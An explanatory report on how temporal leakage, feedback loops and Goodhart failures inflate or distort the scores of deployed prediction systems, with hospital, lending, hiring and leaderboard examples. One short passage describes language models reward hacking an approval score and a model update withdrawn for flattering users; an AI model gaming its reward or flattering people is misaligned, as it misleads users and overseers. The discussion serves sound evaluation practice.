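# Testing and monitoring deployed prediction systems against temporal leakage, feedback loops and metric gaming

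## What temporal leakage, feedback loops and Goodhart failures are

A prediction system is software that uses recorded data to estimate something not yet known. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may soon need intensive care, banks to estimate whether a borrower will default, and video platforms to guess what a visitor will watch. Builders usually test a system on past cases whose outcomes are known, and whoever approves the system relies heavily on the test score.

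A prediction system can score well in testing and still fail in use. Sometimes this happens because the test had too few cases, or because of drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Three other causes are harder to notice because the test looks normal. Temporal leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information that would not have been available when the system had to make its prediction. A feedback loop arises when predictions change later outcomes or data, and people then judge or retrain the system on the changed record. A Goodhart failure, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when a measure improves under pressure to improve it, without progress toward the goal it stands for.

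### How builders test a prediction system

Most of these systems learn from examples. Each example pairs inputs (age, blood pressure, laboratory results) with a label, the recorded outcome that the system should learn to predict. The basic method, which Hardt (2025) calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is to split the examples into training data and test data. The builders may use the training data however they like, but they use the test data only to score the finished model.

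Two times matter for every piece of data in such a test. Prediction time is when the system must give its prediction in real use. Knowledge time is when a piece of data became available to the system, which is often later than the event it describes. Say a nurse draws blood at 6:00, the laboratory posts the result at 9:00, and the hospital's database files that result under 6:00. A system that must predict at 8:00 cannot have the result, even though its recorded time is earlier. Labels have a knowledge time too. As *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out, a label that summarises a period, such as a week, becomes available only when that period ends, whatever date the label carries.

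Now take an invented hospital with 50,000 admissions a year, one per patient. Each year, 2,500 of these patients (5%) deteriorate, meaning they need a transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care or die on the ward. The rate is realistic. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* reports 4.6% for the same two events in 362,926 hospital stays. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports 4.5% of 136,778, using a somewhat different definition that includes emergency-team calls and cardiac arrests.

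The hospital's model flags 5,000 patients a year as high risk. Without any extra treatment, 1,000 of them would deteriorate, so the model's precision, or positive predictive value, is 20%. Its sensitivity is 40%, because it flags 1,000 of the 2,500 patients who would deteriorate. The other 1,500 are among the 45,000 patients without a flag, about 3.3% of whom would deteriorate.

Three other measures are common. To illustrate them, suppose the same hospital's model gives only two probabilities, 20% to everyone it flags and 3.3% to everyone else.

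AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Here 40% of the patients who deteriorate have a flag, compared with 8.4% of the rest (4,000 of 47,500), so the AUC is a modest 0.66.

AUC depends only on the ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though the sickest patients would then appear to be safe. Checking calibration, which measures how well predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies, can catch that kind of error. If 5,000 patients get a probability of 20%, about 1,000 of them should deteriorate. A model can rank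 patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian-tumour model in Van Calster and colleagues' worked example had an AUC of 0.91, yet 23% more women had a malignant tumour than its probabilities implied.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower is better. A flagged patient who deteriorates adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a flagged patient who stays well adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Averaged over all 50,000 patients, the hospital's score is 0.045. A low Brier score is easy to get when the outcome is rare, and predicting 5% for every patient would score 0.0475.

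### One case of each failure

A model that predicts who has high blood pressure has temporal leakage if one of its inputs is whether the person takes drugs for high blood pressure. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) discusses a published study with this flaw. Doctors prescribe the drugs after the diagnosis, so the input does not exist yet for a new patient, and a patient who already takes the drugs has already been diagnosed. The test data include the input anyway, so the model performs very well in the test. The hospital would make the same mistake if its inputs included a request for an intensive-care bed that a doctor wrote after the patient collapsed.

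Researchers define temporal leakage differently. Kapoor and Narayanan use the term only for a bad split of the data, in which some test cases are older than the training cases, as when builders train a model on data from 2025 and test it on data from 2023. They classify the blood-pressure drugs as illegitimate inputs. Wang and colleagues define temporal leakage as the use of any information that would not be available at prediction time, which covers both cases.

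It also covers language models that forecast events, because their training data can leak the outcomes. Builders often backtest such a model by having it predict past events as if from an earlier date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) distinguishes that earlier date from the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training data supposedly stop. If the cutoff is later, the model can learn the outcome from text written between the two dates, even if that text never contains the test question word for word.

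Car navigation can create a feedback loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that predicts a small country road will be the fastest route after a concert, because an accident has half blocked the main road. Enough drivers then take the country road to jam it. The prediction might have been accurate if nobody had seen it. If the app's owners judge or retrain it on that evening's traffic, they are using data that its prediction influenced.

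*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave the general phenomenon its name in machine learning. A prediction is performative if deploying the model changes the data it is meant to predict. The traffic jam prediction defeats itself, but a performative prediction can also fulfil itself. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives medical examples of both kinds. A readmission model's warnings lead to follow-up care that keeps patients out of hospital, while a mortality model's warnings can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

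The invented hospital is the same kind of case as the readmission model. Suppose alerts prompt treatment that halves flagged patients' risk of deteriorating. Then 500 of the 5,000 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 1,000, and the yearly total of deteriorations falls from 2,500 to 2,000. The records will then show that flags were right 10% of the time, compared with 20% in the test. Yet 500 of the 4,500 apparent false alarms are patients who would have deteriorated without the alert, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 4,000.

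In a Goodhart failure, optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which calls this a Goodhart effect, gives the example of a teacher who raises marks because the school wants better grades. Grades go up, but students have learned nothing more, and the grades are now worse evidence of learning than before. The paper distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, according to whether the collapse comes from noise in the proxy, extreme values, the optimiser's own interventions or other people with goals of their own.

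Goodhart argued in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the popular version, "a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure". "Target" there means the measure that people are under pressure to improve. In a prediction system, the target is what one wants to know or improve, and the proxy is the recorded quantity that people use in its place. The hospital's target might be patients who become dangerously ill, and its proxy might be transfers to intensive care. If managers reward wards for having few transfers, staff can improve the figure by delaying transfers.

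Goodhart failures vary in severity. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Raised marks might be an example of the weak law, and delayed transfers of the strong one.

### What the failures have in common

A short formula helps. Write $\theta$ for the model, $D$ for the process that generates cases, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the penalty the model incurs on a single case $z$, such as the squared difference in the Brier score. The model's expected penalty is

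$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

the average over cases that $D$ generates. A test estimates $\text{Risk}(\theta, D_{\text{test}})$. The hospital will live with $\text{Risk}(\theta, D_{\text{use}})$. A bigger test set gives a more precise estimate of the risk under $D_{\text{test}}$ and does nothing about the difference between the two processes, which is why a very large and careful study can be badly wrong about performance in use.

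With leakage, cases from $D_{\text{test}}$ arrive with information from the future attached, and cases from $D_{\text{use}}$ do not.

With feedback, $D_{\text{use}}$ depends on the model. Perdomo and colleagues write it as $D(\theta)$, the data that result from acting on model $\theta$. A test on past cases cannot include this effect, since nobody acted on the model's predictions at the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's overview of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), uses two terms from the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events. Most predictions in use are public, at least to the person who acts on them, while those in a backtest are all private.

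Goodhart failures fit the scheme a little less neatly. The penalty $\ell$ compares predictions with a proxy, which was chosen because it correlated with the goal under the old process. Pressure then changes that relationship. The measured risk may be low in the test and stay low in use, so comparing the two would not reveal the failure. The failure is in the inference from the measured risk to the goal, which the test never covered.

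### Where they overlap and where they differ

Real cases often belong to more than one type. When builders compete on a public set of test questions, some of the questions may end up in the training data. This is leakage, because the model is trained on answers it is later tested on. It is also a Goodhart failure, because the score rises without any rise in ability. *Why machines will still not rule the world* treats this contamination as an extreme case of a more general weakness of fixed tests, which can only show performance on a fixed sample from a fixed distribution.

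Feedback can also cause leakage. Suppose a model's alert at 8:00 prompts a nurse to move a patient to a monitored bed at 8:20. If the hospital later retrains the model on a table that lists the monitored bed among the inputs for 8:00, the new model will learn partly from the old model's alerts.

Feedback and Goodhart failures overlap the most. Borrowers who work out which payment patterns a bank's model rewards may adopt them without becoming any safer to lend to. Fybish and Susnjak suggest that patients who know a "high-risk" label brings extra care may exaggerate their symptoms at discharge. Both cases involve feedback because deploying the model changes the data, and both are Goodhart failures because people make a proxy less reliable by trying to influence it. Perdomo and colleagues treat this sort of gaming as a special case of performative prediction.

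Kehrenberg and colleagues reject the idea that performative prediction is Goodhart's law with a new name, because the data can change without deliberate manipulation. The drivers on the country road, for example, are trying to get home, not to game the app. The argument succeeds if Goodhart's law covers only gaming, which is how most people use it. It is weaker against Manheim and Garrabrant's broader version, which includes cases without deliberate manipulation. In their example, a regulator relies on a model of wind speeds to build windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind.

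A better reason to keep feedback loops and Goodhart failures separate is that each can occur without the other. In the traffic jam example, the app predicts travel time, which is what drivers care about. There is no gap between proxy and goal to exploit, yet the prediction still fails. An employer who hires the applicants with the highest scores on a noisy test will find them, on average, less able than their scores suggest, because luck helped put them at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as a Goodhart effect, although the test did not change the applicants.

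The failures also affect the score differently. Leakage usually inflates it, and a Goodhart failure raises it by definition. Feedback can raise or lower it, and the direction is weak evidence of whether the system does any good. The hospital's model looks worse after launch because its alerts help patients, while a mortality model looks better if doctors give up on the patients it marks as likely to die. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways for a deployed model to achieve a low risk, and a good score in use could come from either. The model can fit the world as it is, which they call learning, or push the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

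The three problems also start at different times. Leakage is present before launch, and the advantage it gave disappears once the system runs on live inputs. Feedback begins when somebody acts on a prediction. Goodhart pressure can begin as soon as someone has a reason to want a better number, which for builders is often long before launch.

### The order of the work

Someone who has to build, approve or audit a system like the hospital's will meet these problems at different stages, and mistakes carry forward. A flawless backtest is of little use if the hospital chose the wrong target, and a backtest on leaky data gives a false baseline for everything that happens after launch. The usual order is:

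1. Choose the target, and the recorded quantity that will stand in for it.
2. Check the data, including the knowledge time of each input and label.
3. Backtest the system on past cases.
4. Test for feedback, before launch, by asking whether predictions will change outcomes.
5. Release the system in stages.
6. Monitor it while its own alerts are changing the outcomes.
7. Retrain it on newer data, some of which it has influenced.
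8. Document the choices and results from every earlier step, so that outsiders can review them.

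## Choosing the target and checking whether the measure can be gamed

Every later check relies on the target being right. If a hospital uses the wrong label, even a precisely measured AUC only shows how well its model does a different job from the one intended.

### Writing down the goal and the proxy

The procedure takes about a page of writing. It works best before anyone trains a model, because afterwards people have scores to defend.

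1. State the goal without mentioning the database. The invented hospital wants to find ward patients who will soon become dangerously ill, early enough for treatment to help.
2. State the proxy exactly as someone would extract it from the records. Here it is a transfer from an ordinary ward to intensive care, or a death on the ward, during the same admission.
3. List the ways to have one without the other.
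4. List everyone who gains if the proxy moves, how they could move it, and what that would cost them.

For step 3, the hospital might start with a patient who nearly dies on the ward while intensive care is full, and then recovers. She counts as someone who stayed well. A patient who goes to intensive care for planned monitoring after surgery counts as dangerously ill, even though he isn't. An alert about a patient who is dying of advanced cancer, and whom no treatment would help, is correct by the proxy but useless for the goal. The list for step 4 would include ward managers who look better with fewer transfers, and a vendor whose contract depends on the AUC.

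The hospital can close some of these gaps by changing the definition, for instance by excluding planned transfers. It can only document the others, so that whoever monitors the system later knows to check for them.

### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a badly chosen proxy comes from American health care. Large health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted the patient's own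 doctor to consider enrolment.

The goal was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and the label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs carefully, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The cost predictions were also well calibrated for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059.

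At the 97th percentile, Black patients were sicker than White patients, with 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8. Black patients with the same number of conditions as White patients cost $1,801 less a year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attributed to barriers to getting care and to patients' dealings with doctors, including mistrust and bias. An accurate prediction of cost therefore had to understate Black patients' needs, even though race was not an input. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

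To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models with the same inputs and method, changing only what the models predicted. The middle columns below show the share of each outcome accounted for by patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
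|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models appear to perform acceptably in every column except the last. A team that compared them only on total cost would have kept the cost label.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions within each score band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

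The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result reflects who gets a high score and doesn't show whether anyone became healthier. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since it misses conditions in patients who never see a doctor. The researchers partly addressed this by checking laboratory values and blood pressure, which showed the same pattern.

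The programme should go to the patients it would help most, but even a perfect measure of need may not identify them. Health systems assume that the sickest patients would benefit most. Testing that assumption requires evidence about the effect of treatment, whichever label is chosen.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The cost label was the wrong proxy from the start. Other proxies work until people rely on them too heavily, and Manheim and Garrabrant classify these failures as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

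Regressional failures can occur even when nobody behaves badly and nothing in the world changes. As with the employer's noisy hiring test, anyone who picks the option with the highest proxy score is selecting partly for luck.

Suppose the hospital's builders train 20 candidate models whose true AUCs have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The test measures each AUC with an independent error whose standard deviation is also 0.01. By a standard approximation, a test has an error of that size when it includes about 820 deteriorations, which is four months of the hospital's admissions. A model's observed AUC is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is its true AUC and $\xi$ is the error. Let $G$ be normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $a$, and let $\xi$ be normally distributed with variance $b$.

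The observed scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.0141$. The largest of 20 normal draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed AUC should be about 0.75 + 1.87 × 0.0141 = 0.776.

To find how much of that lead is real, split the true AUC into a part that moves with the observed one and a remainder $r$:

$$G - \mu = k(M - \mu) + r.$$

Choose $k$ so that $r$ is uncorrelated with $M$. The error is independent of $G$, so the covariance of $G$ and $M$ is $a$, and

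$$\text{Cov}(r, M) = a - k(a + b) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Because the distributions are normal, $r$ is independent of $M$ as well as uncorrelated with it, so $r$ still averages zero for a model chosen for its high $M$. The winner's expected true AUC is therefore $\mu + k(M - \mu)$, where $k$ is the shrinkage factor. Here $k = 0.5$, so we expect the winner's true AUC to be about 0.763 and half of its measured lead over $\mu$ to be noise.

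Choosing the top scorer is still the right decision, since 0.763 is better than 0.75, but recording 0.776 in the approval file would be a mistake. With 200 candidates instead of 20, the best observed score rises to about 0.789 and its true value to 0.769, so a wider search finds a better model, but the winning score overstates its performance by more. With 20 candidates, doubling the number of test cases halves $b$ and raises $k$ to two-thirds. The winning score then falls to 0.773, while the winner's true AUC rises to 0.765.

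The builders will not know $a$ and $b$, but they can estimate $k$ by splitting the test cases at random into two halves and scoring every model on both. If the two sets of scores correlate at $\rho$ across models, then $k$ for the full test is $2\rho/(1+\rho)$. In this example $\rho$ would be about a third. Twenty models give only a rough estimate. Because the builders score every model on the same patients, the models share some error, which shifts all the scores together and does not affect the choice. The simplest check is to score the chosen model once more, on cases nobody used to choose it.

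This kind of selection happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous language models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues report larger gains from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Most of them also worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, though the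 experiment with identical copies does not depend on either problem.

Normally distributed errors are the mild case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error depend on the goal, with covariance $c$. The shrinkage factor then becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. If the goal varies more than the error, raising the proxy keeps raising the goal, although the proxy barely distinguishes good from better among the very highest scorers.

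Errors are more dangerous when they have a thick tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that if the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the correlation between proxy and goal can turn negative among the top values. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes the proxy going from useless to harmful as the tail thickens. The danger also depends on how the errors relate to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large errors tend to accompany poor results, and a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster.

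For a hospital, a huge error in a candidate's observed AUC most likely comes from a bug or a leak. Suppose each of the 20 candidates has a 5% chance of containing a leak that adds 0.10 to its observed AUC. The chance that at least one has such a leak is 64%, and a leaky model will nearly always score highest. Its observed AUC would be around 0.85 and its true AUC around 0.75, but the shrinkage formula would still give an estimate of 0.80. If a candidate scores far above the others, the hospital should check it for bugs and leaks before shrinking its score.

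### Extreme values, interventions and opponents

In an extremal failure, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relationship does not hold. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit, so that the highest readings are the least reliable. Developers of language models often train them to raise a score that stands for human approval. Early in training, a higher score goes with better answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation then leads to answers of a kind that was rare in the scorer's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users.)

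Evaluators can check for gaming by measuring the goal directly in the cases where the proxy is highest. The hospital could have doctors read the charts of the 100 patients with the highest risk scores. It should repeat this as the optimisation continues, because the change can be abrupt and passing an early check is weak evidence about later values.

Causal failures happen when people act on a measure that correlates with the goal but does not affect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. On a hospital ward, nurses take vital signs more often when a patient worries them, so frequent measurement predicts deterioration. If the hospital orders hourly measurements for everybody, the frequency no longer distinguishes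 the patients who worry them. Before acting on a proxy, someone should draw a causal diagram and check whether the action would affect the goal or only the proxy. A small randomised trial that measures both can settle doubtful cases.

Adversarial failures involve other people with their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. Model builders can also game a measure, as can forecasters who place correlated bets to top a ranking. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from Chatbot Arena, its win rate on a test built from the same kind of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. A useful check is to pay someone with inside knowledge to raise the proxy without improving the goal, and to record what it cost.

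### When people change their inputs

That cost is central to the model of gaming in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015). The paper starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

In the model, the school publishes a rule $f$ that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with inputs $x$ may change them to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and picks the $y$ that maximises $f(y) - c(x,y)$. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so a rejected applicant changes inputs only if $c(x,y) < 2$ for some accepted $y$. The school wants its decisions to be correct for the original inputs.

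A school that anticipates gaming can still classify applicants accurately by raising its threshold, but partly at the expense of honest applicants. Suppose the school wants families that already own at least 100 books, a place is worth $500 to a family, and books cost $5 each. The school should require 199 books. A family with 100 books will spend $495 on 99 more, while a family with 99 would have to spend $500 and so would gain nothing. The school now classifies every family correctly, but those with between 100 and 198 books have to buy some they don't want.

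Book-buying has what Hardt and colleagues call a separable cost, which depends on the difference between a value for the new inputs and a value for the old ones. They give efficient algorithms for such costs. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. For costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can find even a locally optimal one. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out finding a decent rule for a particular bank.

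The original model treats every change as gaming, which is often unfair. A borrower who starts paying on time becomes safer to lend to, while one who rents a tradeline (paying to appear on a stranger's well-run credit account) improves only their credit file. Both examples come from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025). In its simulations, a lender that expected gaming generally produced more real improvement than one that ignored it, though the effect depended on how many applicants were creditworthy to begin with. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) found that classifiers trained to allow for real improvement had the lowest error on its test data. Both results depend on assumptions about how people behave. For a real system, the question for each input is whether the actual outcome would change if a person changed that input in the easiest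 way available.

Checking people's claims can change whether earning a qualification or faking it costs them less. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example in which being accepted by a lender is worth 1 unit. An applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2. Someone who is caught ends up 2 units worse off than someone who is accepted. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%. Whether an input is easy to game therefore depends on the lender's checks as well as on the input.

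A proxy can also become much easier to game because of outside events. The clearest recent field evidence comes from job applications, which took effort to tailor before language models were common. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a price and a short written proposal. Before language models spread, tailoring an application one standard deviation more raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Afterward, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion.

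*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform's April 2023 launch of a one-click tool for writing applications. The correlation between tailoring and a reply from the employer fell by 51.8%, including for applications written without the tool. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the fall cannot be attributed to the tool alone. Employers relied more on work history, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Work history is harder to fake, but relying on it disadvantages newcomers. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models made cover letters less informative, because they improved weaker applicants' letters most.

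The extent of the damage is less clear. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where applications carried no information, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages over about five months. The findings are compatible, since overall hiring can stay level while different people get the jobs, but nobody has yet directly observed the simulated shift in who gets hired. For an auditor, this means that an estimate of the damage from gaming can go out of date quickly.

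### Defences and their objections

Scoring the chosen model on cases that nobody used to choose it removes the upward bias that comes from picking the highest scorer. The hospital would need four months of admissions for a new test as precise as the old one. Patients and treatments may change in that time, so a lower score might reflect drift.

Reusing a test set may also do less harm than theory suggests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, yet the scores on the two parts agreed closely, typically differing by less than one percentage point of accuracy among the best entries. Most of the competitions where the scores differed more had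 tiny test sets or had not split the cases at random.

**Limited queries.** A test set can still give badly misleading scores when each query depends on earlier results. For example, 1,000 "models" could guess by coin flip on 10,000 test cases with evenly split yes-or-no outcomes. If we score each model, reverse the answers of any that did worse than 50%, and let all 1,000 vote, the vote will be right on about 60% of the test cases but only 50% of new ones.

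Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, proposed a remedy in 2015. Builders work freely on the training data and submit each result to an algorithm that controls access to the test set. If the training and test scores agree, the algorithm reports only that they agree. If they differ, it returns an approximate test score. Builders can then query the test set an enormous number of times, provided that they do not overfit too often.

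Roelofs and colleagues doubt that limiting reuse makes much practical difference, and they are probably right for a large random test set. But Kaggle entrants were mostly trying to build good models, and a vendor with a contract at stake may behave differently. At minimum, the hospital should log every query and its result, because the shrinkage calculation requires the scores of all the candidates, including those the builders rejected. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score and cap the number of private versions.

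**Guardrail measures.** A guardrail is a quantity that must not get worse while people improve the main measure. If the hospital rewards wards for making few transfers to intensive care, it could track deaths on the ward and how ill patients are when they reach intensive care, since delayed transfers should worsen both. Too many guardrails will cause frequent false alarms, and staff will learn to explain alarms away. Ten independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will raise at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

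Somebody also has to think of the right guardrail. The cost software would have passed one that compared predicted with actual costs for each race. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies, which helps if the proxies' errors are unrelated. Averaging two equally noisy tests raises the shrinkage factor in the example from a half to two-thirds. But averaging medical cost with the number of clinic visits would do little for patients who struggle to get care, because both figures understate their needs.

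A rule is harder to game when people cannot see it, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is fragile because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. Secrecy also conflicts with a refused borrower's right to an explanation. A lender can ease this conflict by explaining its rule but keeping secret its test cases and which files it audits.

Changing the measure regularly makes scores from different years impossible to compare. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also describes a proof that benchmarks that add harder cases as models improve can stall after a few rounds.

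The hospital can audit the goal itself by having doctors review a random sample of charts and judge which patients became dangerously ill, without knowing whom the model flagged. This is the most direct defence and the most expensive. If 20% of flagged patients deteriorate, reviewing 400 of their charts will estimate that figure to within about four percentage points. But 400 charts from unflagged patients will contain only about 13 deteriorations, too few to show much about the kinds of patient the model misses.

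Audits of people's claims also sometimes lead to false accusations. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, society does best with the least checking that deters faking, because any more only adds false accusations. A firm that does not bear the harm of those accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild ones.

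## Checking features and labels for information from the future

A hospital's database contains more information about a past admission than it did during the patient's stay. Results arrive late, nurses catch up on their notes, and coders add diagnoses after discharge. Developers who train a model on the finished record can easily include features (inputs) that will not be available when the model makes predictions.

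### Diagnoses that arrive after discharge

American hospitals describe each stay with diagnostic codes, mainly for billing, and coders finalise them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs, would "predict" death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions from the public MIMIC-IV database, and 2% of these ended in death. Logistic regression, a simple, long-established method, reached an AUC of 0.976 on test cases. Published models that used much more of the same records had done worse.

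Among the most influential codes, the one for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98. Another model relied partly on a code for superficial injury to the cornea. The researchers suggest that doctors document a scratched eye when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code is a sign of survival. Someone checking the feature list for obviously fatal diagnoses would miss this code.

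Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's codes as features, although the database's documentation warns against it. They did not rerun those studies, so we don't know how much of each score came from the codes. They suspect the problem is at least as bad in private hospital data but have no direct evidence.

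Hospitals also mark whether each condition was present on admission, but keeping only the codes with that flag doesn't prevent leakage. Coders add the flag after they assign the code, and it describes when the condition existed rather than when anyone knew about it. For example, if a patient arrives with abdominal pain and doctors diagnose appendicitis the next day, the appendicitis was present on admission, but the record on the first morning contained only "unspecified abdominal pain". Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided that no later dispute with an insurer changed them. A list of the patient's problems can also work if every entry has a reliable timestamp.

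### How common leakage is

Leakage also occurs outside medicine. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that together had found leakage in 294 papers. They distinguish eight types. Four come from failing to separate training and test data: having no test set, preprocessing both sets together, choosing features on both together, and leaving duplicates across them. A fifth is the use of illegitimate features, like the blood-pressure drugs. In the other three, the test cases are older than the training cases, depend on them (as when both include the same patient), or are a biased sample.

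By May 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan's running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They wrote in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that this total was probably a vast underestimate. But most of these papers may not involve information from the future. Only nine of the 41 reviews on the list mention illegitimate features or test cases older than the training cases. Those nine cover 242 papers, 156 of them from one review of legal research, and some of the 242 will have other errors instead. The list also leaves out fields that nobody has checked, so it cannot be used to estimate an overall rate.

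*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed research on language models in computer security and found leakage of some kind in 57% of the papers. In an accompanying experiment, adding a fifth of the test cases to the training data raised a score that combines precision and sensitivity by 0.08 to 0.11.

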